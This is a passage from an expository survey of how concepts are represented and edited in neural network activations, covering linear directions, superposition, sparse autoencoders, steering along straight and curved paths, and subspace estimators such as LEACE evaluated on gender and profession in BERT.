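# Representing and editing concepts in neural network latent spaces: subspace and cluster methods

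## Activations, directions, subspaces and clusters

A neural network turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds numbers according to weights set in training. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the input, called its activation. Nobody chooses what these numbers stand for, so researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do, search them for properties that people can name, such as the gender of the person in a biography, the day of the week or the toxicity of a comment. Some researchers then change the numbers to change what the network does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the search for such properties back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread a concept over many units at once.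 A concept spread out like this does not show up in any single number, so the field talks about directions, subspaces and clusters.

### How a transformer carries activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each one. Each layer then computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the name "residual stream" for the running total of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's attention heads move information between tokens' vectors, and its multilayer perceptron processes each vector separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

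Each layer only adds to the stream, so whatever it adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. The vector at layer 12 therefore contains the accumulated output of layers 1 to 12. Researchers usually study one such vector, taken for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, it has 2,304.

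The individual entries of the residual stream have no special significance. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the whole stream is rotated, and every matrix connected to it is rotated to match, the entries change but the model behaves identically. The rotation preserves only the arrangement of activations relative to one another.

### Concepts and the shapes they make

Here, a concept is a labelled variable. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. In its dataset of short biographies, for example, gender has two outcomes and profession has 28. Under this definition, any property that someone can label is a concept, even if the network doesn't use it.

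Suppose a network's activations have only two entries, so that each comment fed to it becomes a point on a plane. Suppose also that the toxic comments have a mean, or entry-by-entry average, of (5, 6), and the harmless ones have a mean of (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the toxic mean gives (3, 4), an arrow that runs from the harmless mean to the toxic one. This is the difference in means, the standard quick way to get a direction for a concept. Only the heading of a direction matters, so we can divide the arrow by its length, 5, to get a unit vector (an arrow of length 1), v = (0.6, 0.8).

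Suppose a new comment has activation x = (3, 1). To find the dot product of x and v, we multiply their matching entries and add the results: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Since v has length 1, this number is how far x extends along v. The projection of x onto v is the part of x that lies along v, which is 2.6 × v = (1.56, 2.08). It is like the shadow x would cast on the line through v if light fell at right angles to that line.

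The simplest subspace is a line through the origin. The next simplest is a plane through the origin, like a large flat board passing through the corner of a room. Every point on the plane is some amount of one direction plus some amount of another. Projection onto the plane is again a shadow. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection matrix is P = UUᵀ, and I − P gives the part that the projection leaves out, where I is the identity matrix. Shifting the plane away from the origin without tilting it gives an affine subspace. Activations can easily lie on a shifted plane because their mean need not be zero.

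A cluster is a group of nearby points, and its mean is called its centroid. The most common way to find clusters is k-means, which starts with a guess at k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until no point changes cluster. Covariance describes a cluster's shape. For each pair of entries, it records the average product of their deviations from the mean, so a positive value means that the two entries tend to rise and fall together. A Gaussian extends the bell curve to many dimensions. It is densest at its mean and thins out in ellipses whose stretch and tilt depend on the covariance. A manifold is a shape like a bent wire or a curved sheet. If the seven days of the week sit around a ring, the ring is a one-dimensional manifold, although it takes a two-dimensional plane to contain it.

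### The linear representation hypothesis

Informally, the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions, so the more an input has of a concept, the further its activation lies along that concept's direction. The idea began with word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the embeddings of a small language model, the step from "queen" to "king" nearly equals the step from "woman" to "man", so one gender direction fits both pairs. Even in early word vectors, this pattern was inconsistent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests of this form but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

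Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied the idea to activations inside image classifiers. The user collects a few dozen pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with some random pictures, and runs both sets through the network. A linear classifier, called a probe when used this way, learns to tell the two sets apart from their activations at one layer. The vector perpendicular to its boundary is the "concept activation vector" for stripes. To test whether stripes affect how the network classifies zebras, the user calculates the share of zebra photos for which a tiny step along the vector would raise the network's "zebra" output. This share is the concept's score. Because a classifier will draw a boundary between almost any two sets, even randomly chosen images yield a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure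 with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and rejected any concept whose score did not differ consistently from one half.

The usual phrasing for language models comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which treats features of the input as directions in activation space. A "feature" usually means a property that the network itself picks out, whether or not anyone has a name for it. Lee and colleagues count two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They object that the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false because researchers have found curved cases such as the days of the week, which form a ring, while the weak form, that some features are directions, can't be refuted by any counterexample. They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, and their best argument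 for this comes from a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate when the label was "mine or yours" instead, which shows that a probe can fail because the experimenter has picked the wrong label.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe's weights and a difference in means are different kinds of object, even when they look like the same list of numbers. Suppose both equal (3, 4), and we then halve the unit used for the first entry of every activation, so that its value doubles. The difference in means becomes (6, 4), but the probe's weights must become (1.5, 4) to give the same readings. The two vectors now point in different directions only because the units changed, and the best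 direction for reading a concept need not be the best one for changing it.

### More features than dimensions

A space with 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis proposes that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features in a plane, with their directions 120° apart. If a single feature is active with strength t, the activation's dot products with the three directions are t for that feature and −t/2 for the other two, so setting negative values to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. If all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel, and the activation is the same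 as if none were active. The arrangement works as long as few features are active together.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to undo this packing without labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the d's are learned directions that together form a dictionary. In the plain version, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries of 73,728 directions, 32 for every dimension. Researchers then name a direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that directions found this way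 are easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. But Korznikov and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the SAE held at or near random values, and these scored about as well as fully trained SAEs (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing). A direction with a sensible name is therefore only a candidate for something the network represents, and it needs further testing.

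### Two basic edits

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation x while the model runs, giving x + αv, where α sets the strength. With x = (3, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, the result is (6, 5), and the projection onto v rises from 2.6 to 7.6. In language models, experimenters often add the same vector at every token of the prompt and the answer.

Removal subtracts the projection, so x becomes x − (x·v)v. In the example that is (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with v is zero. Here the size of the change depends on x, since each activation loses its whole component along v. The mean of the toxic comments, (5, 6), has a reading of 7.8 and moves to (0.32, −0.24). The mean of the harmless comments, (2, 2), has a reading of 2.8 and moves to the same point. The two means now coincide, though the two clouds may still differ in shape. For a concept that occupies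 several directions, the same edit multiplies x by I − P.

### Readable, used, separately editable

Three claims about how a concept relates to a part of activation space are easy to confuse. The concept is readable there if a probe can predict it from the activations. The model uses that part of the space if its later computation depends on the activations there. The concept is separately editable there if changing those activations alters only that concept.

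Readability is the easiest property to establish, but a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task that assigns random labels to word types. A probe that also scores well on this task can learn arbitrary labels. A concept can also be readable from more than one subspace. Naowarat and colleagues found two distinct subspaces of BERT, an older language model, from which gender was equally easy to read.

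Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features active on the word "green", both activated by similar-looking texts. Inhibiting one changed the answer from green to red. Inhibiting the other had no effect on that answer, but when the researchers asked for the hexadecimal code of green, it changed the code to that of blue. The model used the second feature for a different question, so the null result from the first prompt alone would have been misleading. The features a probe relies on can also differ widely in their effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating features used by both the probe and the model flipped the model's output far more often than ablating an equal number used only by the probe.

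*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the tokens for patches containing objects affected the answer even though a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the probe could easily read the count from those tokens, but they no longer affected the answer. Anyone using probe accuracy to choose where to intervene would have chosen the wrong layer.

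Separate editability is the hardest of the three to get. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the textbook condition for it, which is that different features have perpendicular directions. If w is the direction for another concept, adding αv to the activation x changes that concept's reading from w·x to w·x + α(w·v), and the extra term is zero when w and v are perpendicular. This guarantee covers only linear readings at the edited layer, because later layers are nonlinear and can mix features that were separate.

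In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models toward one behaviour at a time and had another model score the resulting text on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas steering along random directions moved the scores by about 0.007. The angle between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best refinement of it 23%. Part of the reason is that the effects often differ depending on which of the two behaviours is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made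 it less thorough. The angle is the same in both cases, so it could not have predicted both results.

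## Concepts that need more than one direction

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) states the linear representation hypothesis formally and addresses how to measure distances in activation space. The angle between two directions depends on this choice, which a language model's training does not determine. The paper's theory fits concepts with two values, such as male and female. Concepts with more values, such as the days of the week, can form triangles, circles or longer curves, and editing them then takes more than adding a multiple of one vector.

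### The linear claim, stated formally

A language model scores each possible next token y by the dot product λ·γ(y), where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is the token's fixed vector. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores to give the token's probability.

Park and colleagues define a concept through counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For gender, "king" and "queen" are one pair and "man" and "woman" are another. The concept has a linear representation if differences such as γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) all point the same way. Park and colleagues average these differences to estimate the shared direction. This direction works as a probe because λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) equals the log-odds of "queen" against "king".

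Steering requires a second direction, this one in activation space. Adding it to the activation λ must make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the probabilities for any causally separable concept. A concept is causally separable from gender if it can vary freely regardless of gender, such as whether a word is English or French.

We can't use ordinary angles to determine how the two directions relate, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If we multiply every token vector γ(y) by an invertible matrix A, and every activation λ by the inverse of A's transpose, each score λ·γ(y) stays the same, and so does the model's output. But the angles between token vectors can change a great deal. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular, which they call the causal inner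 product. In *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) it takes the form aᵀΣ⁻¹b, where Σ is a covariance matrix.

Suppose the token vectors have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 4 and 1, the gender direction is (2, 1), and the English-to-French direction is (2, −1). The ordinary dot product of the two directions is 4 − 1 = 3, so they look far from perpendicular. The causal inner product divides each term by the variance of its entry, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. The steering vector for gender is Σ⁻¹(2, 1) = (0.5, 1). Adding it to λ raises the gender reading by 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 and changes the language reading by 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0. Adding the probe direction (2, 1) instead would shift the language reading by 3. This illustrates the difference between reading and editing directions that Yao and colleagues describe.

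Ordinary angles are still sometimes a fair guide to whether concepts are independent. According to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, can make the directions for independent concepts almost perpendicular even though the training objective doesn't require it.

The theory describes only the final activation, whereas most editing experiments work at earlier layers. It also needs pairs of single tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can differ in several concepts at once. Lee and colleagues add that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge has no natural opposite.

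### Categories as simplices

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to categories by giving each value its own vector. They proved that, under one condition, the vectors for a concept with k values form a simplex with k − 1 dimensions. The simplex is a line segment for two values, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

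The condition is that, for every possible set of probabilities over the values, some text produces those probabilities. If the vector for "bird" lay exactly halfway between those for "mammal" and "reptile", its score would always be the average of their scores, so no text could make "bird" the most likely of the three. More generally, the condition means that no value's vector can be a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights, so the vectors are the corners of a simplex.

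The same paper links hierarchy to right angles between vectors. Under the causal inner product, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal", so a model could in principle change the kind of animal without changing whether the text is about an animal. The team tested these predictions in Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning.

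Finding such shapes in a real model is only weak evidence for the theory, though. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of both papers, reports that the same right angles and polytopes (the many-cornered shapes that include simplices) appear practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, four random points form a tetrahedron and random directions are nearly perpendicular. Simplices also appear in ordinary classifiers. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes work on "neural collapse", in which the activations for each class converge on their own corner of a simplex at the final layer.

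### The weekday circle

If the weekdays formed a regular simplex, every day would be equally far from every other, so Monday would be no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange weekdays in calendar order around a circle. The weekdays can still form an irregular simplex, because seven points can be the corners of a six-dimensional simplex and also look like a circle in the plane where they vary most.

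Engels and colleagues wanted to separate truly multi-dimensional features from bundles of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two groups that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, which they call a mixture. Their example of a mixture is dog breed, if each breed has its own axis and only one axis is active at a time, so a simplex of this kind counts as reducible. A circle meets neither condition. If a point on the unit circle has a horizontal coordinate of 0.6, its vertical coordinate must be 0.8 or −0.8, and no rotation removes this dependence.

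One search for irreducible features grouped directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that had small angles between them. It then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the one for weekdays ranked 9th for irreducibility, the one for years of the 20th century 15th, and the one for months 28th. These groups formed circles, usually in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

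Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, posing 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the weekday problems and 125 of the month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

To intervene, the team reduced the activations on the weekday token to five principal components and trained a linear probe to map them onto a unit circle, with the days evenly spaced. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside that plane with its average over all prompts. At early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with the other day's. It usually worked better than swapping all five components.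 When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

These circles still fit inside a plane, so a linear projection can isolate them, and Engels and colleagues call them "linear" in that sense. But one number is not enough to represent each of these concepts. Engels and colleagues also say they don't know why they found so few interpretable examples.

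### Steering along a curve

To move a model's answer gradually from Monday to Thursday, ordinary steering follows a straight line between the two days' average activations. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, adjacent days are 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart, and Monday and Thursday are 154.3° apart. The midpoint of the line between them is then cos(77.1°) ≈ 0.22 from the centre. It isn't close to any of the days, since its distances to them range from 0.81 to 1.22. The midpoint of the arc from Monday to Thursday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.45 from each.

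Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the curved route in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions with PCA, and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every average.

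They built a matching curve from the model's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day of the week and one for all other tokens combined. They averaged these lists for each answer, took the square root of each entry, and measured Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary distance between the square-rooted lists divided by √2. The outputs also formed a ring, because the model put most of its probability on one day and much of the rest on that day's neighbours.

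Before steering, Wurgaft and colleagues measured distances in activation space, both along the fitted curve and in a straight line, and compared them with distances along the output curve.

| Concept | Number of values | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

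The figures for letters and ages should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers gave the spline their true order. Distance along any curve that passes through points in a fixed order grows with the number of steps between them, so two curves with the same order will have highly correlated distances unless their spacing is very uneven. For weekdays and months, the researchers took the order from the activations.

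The steering experiment is stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one value's average to another's in 50 steps and recorded the output at each step. Along the curve, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. One possible reason is that the straight line passes close to the centre of the circle. If the circle has radius 1, the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.25 from the centre where it crosses the radius to Tuesday. Another may be that, in the simplex, a blend of Monday's and Thursday's corners contains nothing specific to Tuesday.

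To score the paths, the team added up how far the outputs strayed from the curve of natural outputs. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight one. Across the four concepts, the curved path did 2.8 times better on average. Some of this advantage may come from changing less of the activation, not from the curvature, because straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, while curved steering replaced only the 64 fitted components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation.

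In the reverse test, the researchers chose 20 points along the output curve and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line and covered only the first 32 principal components. The paths it found bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the optimised path, against 42% for a straight line. For ages, the figures were lower, at 47% and 24%. The optimiser did not use the activation curve, so the bend must come from how the model turns activations into outputs.

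The method also worked in two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model long random walks across it, from which the model learned which words were neighbours. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface moved the model's predictions horizontally with little vertical change, and steering along the other moved them vertically with little horizontal change. This comes close to separate editability, but the concept was artificial and the researchers had built it with two independent coordinates.

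### What lies between the days

A spline drawn through the averages includes points between them, whether or not the model uses those points. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that the model does use them, because "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea directly and concluded that the ring behaves more like seven separate states.

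They first repeated the steering at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B instead of layer 28. Moving at a constant speed around the ring now changed the output in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affected the activation at layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards like spokes, which fits the earlier finding that the answer depends on the angle. At layer 28 the response was smoother, probably because so little computation remains before the output. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw therefore don't show that the model treats the day of the week as a continuous quantity.

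The gaps between the days don't seem to encode the time of day either. Naming a clock time shifted the activation around the ring by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and unrelated phrases such as "notably dusty" shifted it by a similar amount. Gupta and colleagues then steered the activation on prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push outside the weekday plane, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

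When a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved from one day's position towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. Activations from web text also left the gaps between days mostly empty, once the researchers had subtracted the shift that each context gave equally to all seven days.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the sensitivity result. Low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a model naturally uses, and the scores of the weekday tokens themselves account for much of the pattern. The tests with clock times and web text don't assume that low sensitivity marks those states. The practical case for the curved route still holds, because a path from Monday to Thursday along the ring passes through the real averages for Tuesday and Wednesday.

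### Continuous quantities and behaviours

Weekdays have only seven values, so they are a poor test of whether models can use a continuous curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that can vary smoothly, the mean of a bell-shaped distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from such a distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. As the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the model's activations traced a smooth, bent path.

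The researchers then tried to move the model's belief from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Going halfway along the straight line towards the activations for 700 made the predicted distribution much too wide, although they had meant to leave its spread unchanged. For comparison, an even blend of the two end distributions has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of about 224. Steering along a spline kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

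A wide distribution can occur naturally in the model. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in a list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predictions also widened, then narrowed again over about 300 tokens. The curve for a fixed standard deviation is the right path for an experimenter who wants to change only the mean, but the model doesn't follow it when its evidence changes.

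The same experiment shows that a set of linear probes can classify a curved concept accurately even when no single direction represents the whole concept. A linear classifier that chose among nine values of the mean reached 99% accuracy at the last layer, but a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked only on nearby values and got worse further along the curve.

It is less certain whether curves help with broader behaviours. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies traits such as wealth-seeking and enthusiasm. Its method maps an activation into a new space whose coordinates include products of the original entries, moves it in a straight line there, and maps it back, which produces a curved path in the original space. The method keeps the part of the activation that the mapping can't reproduce. The paper reports better steering than with straight lines in two small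 models. It also reports that the activation spaces are strongly curved, but its measure divides a distance in activation space by a distance between compressed codes that another network has learned. Rescaling the codes would change this ratio, so the ratio alone is not good evidence of curvature.

### Sparse autoencoders on curved concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds activations from single directions, even when a concept lies on a curve such as a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish several ways an SAE may represent such a curve. It may use a small, fixed group of directions that are active together and span the space containing the curve. It may tile the curve, with a separate direction for each stretch, such as one for each day. Or it may dilute the curve across many overlapping directions, more than either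 of the other solutions needs.

Five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution. Adding more directions kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well past the number of dimensions the curve occupies. On the curve for calendar years, some directions responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. Someone looking at only one of these directions would be unlikely to recognise a timeline, and steering with it could push an activation off the curve.

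This makes it harder to find curves by grouping similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did. On the unit circle, the directions for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but those for Monday and Thursday have one of −0.90, so a search based on angles can easily miss that the days belong together. Bhalla and colleagues looked at which directions are often or rarely active together. They used an Ising model, a model from physics that estimates how strongly each pair is linked after accounting for how often each direction is active and for its links to all the others. It correctly grouped directions for colours, days and temperatures where cosine similarity did not, but this comparison used only nine directions. Applied to the full dictionary, the method also found a previously unknown curve for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues call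 such regrouping a workaround, because directions that respond to several things at once blur the signal.

### When one direction is enough

Curved steering has worked best on concepts whose values the researchers could order in advance, and most of those concepts have few values. The model also answered with the concept's values, so an output curve was easy to build. Wurgaft and colleagues note that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) has neither advantage, because it has no agreed list of values and shows up across whole answers rather than in one token.

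A single direction works well for many concepts with two values. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites a 2023 result by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which a simple linear probe distinguished true statements from false ones across many topics and datasets. For such a concept, the spline method joins only two averages, and the smoothest curve through two points is a straight line, so it follows the same path as the difference in means. The path can curve only when there are labelled examples in between, such as statements of graded certainty or answers with varying amounts of flattery.

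## Estimating a concept's subspace from labelled texts

Researchers usually estimate a concept's subspace from labelled texts, such as biographies marked "nurse" or "surgeon". They run each text through the network and record its activation at one layer. An estimator then computes a subspace from the activations and labels. It returns either a basis (a set of directions that span the subspace) or a projection matrix P, which splits an activation x into Px, inside the subspace, and x − Px, outside it. Naowarat and colleagues ran five estimators on the same data and got subspaces with very different properties.

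### Five estimators

Multinomial logistic regression, an ordinary probe, assigns a weight vector to each value of the concept. The score for a value is the dot product of its weight vector with x, plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable, and the resulting weight vectors span the estimated subspace.

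Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also separates the classes, but it uses their means and covariances. It finds directions along which the class means are far apart relative to the spread within each class. With two classes, the direction is Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference in means and Σ is the within-class covariance. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which each class varies widely.

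Centroid PCA averages the activations of each class and takes the principal components of those averages, so it does not use the spread within classes. The covariance estimator codes each label as 1 or 0 and computes its covariance with each entry of the activation. With two classes, the resulting vector is a multiple of the difference in class means.

LEACE, a concept-erasure method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, finds the same subspace as the covariance estimator. The other four methods project each activation orthogonally onto the subspace, but LEACE projects it obliquely, at an angle that depends on the covariance of all the activations.

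### Four activations

Suppose the activations (3, 2) and (−1, −2) have the concept, and (1, 2) and (−3, −2) lack it. The group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0), and both centroid PCA and the covariance estimator give the horizontal axis. This axis is not very good for reading the concept. The horizontal entries are 3 and −1 with the concept, and 1 and −3 without it, so no single threshold classifies more than three of the four points correctly.

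The probe that best separates the two classes has direction (1, −1). Its dot product is 1 with both points that have the concept and −1 with both that lack it. LDA gives the same direction, because the points within each class do not vary along it.

If we remove the probe's direction by subtracting each point's projection onto it, the points with the concept move to (2.5, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), and the points without it move to (1.5, 1.5) and (−2.5, −2.5). The class averages still differ, at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The rule "the concept is present if the first entry is above 2" is right for three of the four points, whereas guessing would be right for two. If we remove the horizontal axis instead, each class has one point at (0, 2) and one at (0, −2), so no classifier can tell the classes apart.

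So (1, −1) is perfect for measuring the concept but bad for removing it, and the reverse is true of (1, 0). LEACE avoids this trade-off in this example by measuring the concept along (1, −1) and subtracting along (1, 0). For (3, 2) the measurement is 1, so LEACE subtracts (1, 0) and leaves (2, 2). Each class ends up with one point at (2, 2) and one at (−2, −2).

### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

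Naowarat and colleagues evaluate a subspace with four measures, each of which requires a new linear probe. Two of these are retention, the accuracy of a probe trained to predict the concept from Px, and leakage, the accuracy of a probe trained to predict it from x − Px. A subspace captures a concept well if retention is high and leakage is low. In the four-point example, the probe's direction has 100% retention and 75% leakage, while the difference in means has 75% retention and 50% leakage, and 50% is no better than guessing.

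Purity and interference test whether a subspace meant for one concept, such as gender, also captures another, such as profession. Both are error rates of a probe that predicts profession, from Px for purity and from x − Px for interference. High purity means that the gender subspace contains little information about profession, and low interference means that erasing gender has left profession intact.

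These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy of a probe on the whole activation and the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. For example, if a probe on the whole activation does badly, low leakage is little evidence that the subspace captures the concept.

The researchers also split the data three ways, estimating the subspace on one part, training the probes on another, and reporting scores on the rest. Earlier work on erasure often used the same texts for the subspace and the probes. LEACE guarantees zero leakage in that case, so such a test can't show whether LEACE would also remove the concept from new texts.

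### Gender and profession in BERT

The text study used short biographies labelled by gender and profession, and BERT turned each one into a single vector. The table gives the results as percentages. Profession purity and interference are error rates for predicting gender, and the last row shows the best value the researchers expected for each measure.

| Estimator | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Profession retention | Profession leakage | Profession purity | Profession interference |
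|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Centroid PCA | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

Logistic regression and LEACE each found a subspace in BERT from which gender could be predicted with 99.3% accuracy. After the researchers removed the logistic regression subspace, a new probe could still predict gender with 98.7% accuracy, so BERT must also encode nearly all of its gender information outside that subspace. Removing the LEACE subspace reduced accuracy to 58.6%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing.

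LEACE's retention and purity equal LDA's, and its leakage and interference are within 0.1 points of the covariance estimator's. This follows from the algebra, since LEACE measures the concept much as LDA does and subtracts it along the covariance directions, as in the four-point example. LEACE and the covariance estimator use the same subspace and differ only in the angle of projection, which affects how much of an activation is assigned to that subspace.

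The results for profession are worse. A probe could predict gender from the profession subspace found by centroid PCA with an error rate of only 0.8%. Erasing the LEACE profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, whereas erasing the LEACE gender subspace raised the error rate for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. The profession subspace is built from 28 professions and has more dimensions than the one-dimensional gender subspace, so it has more room for information about other concepts.

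### When labels go together

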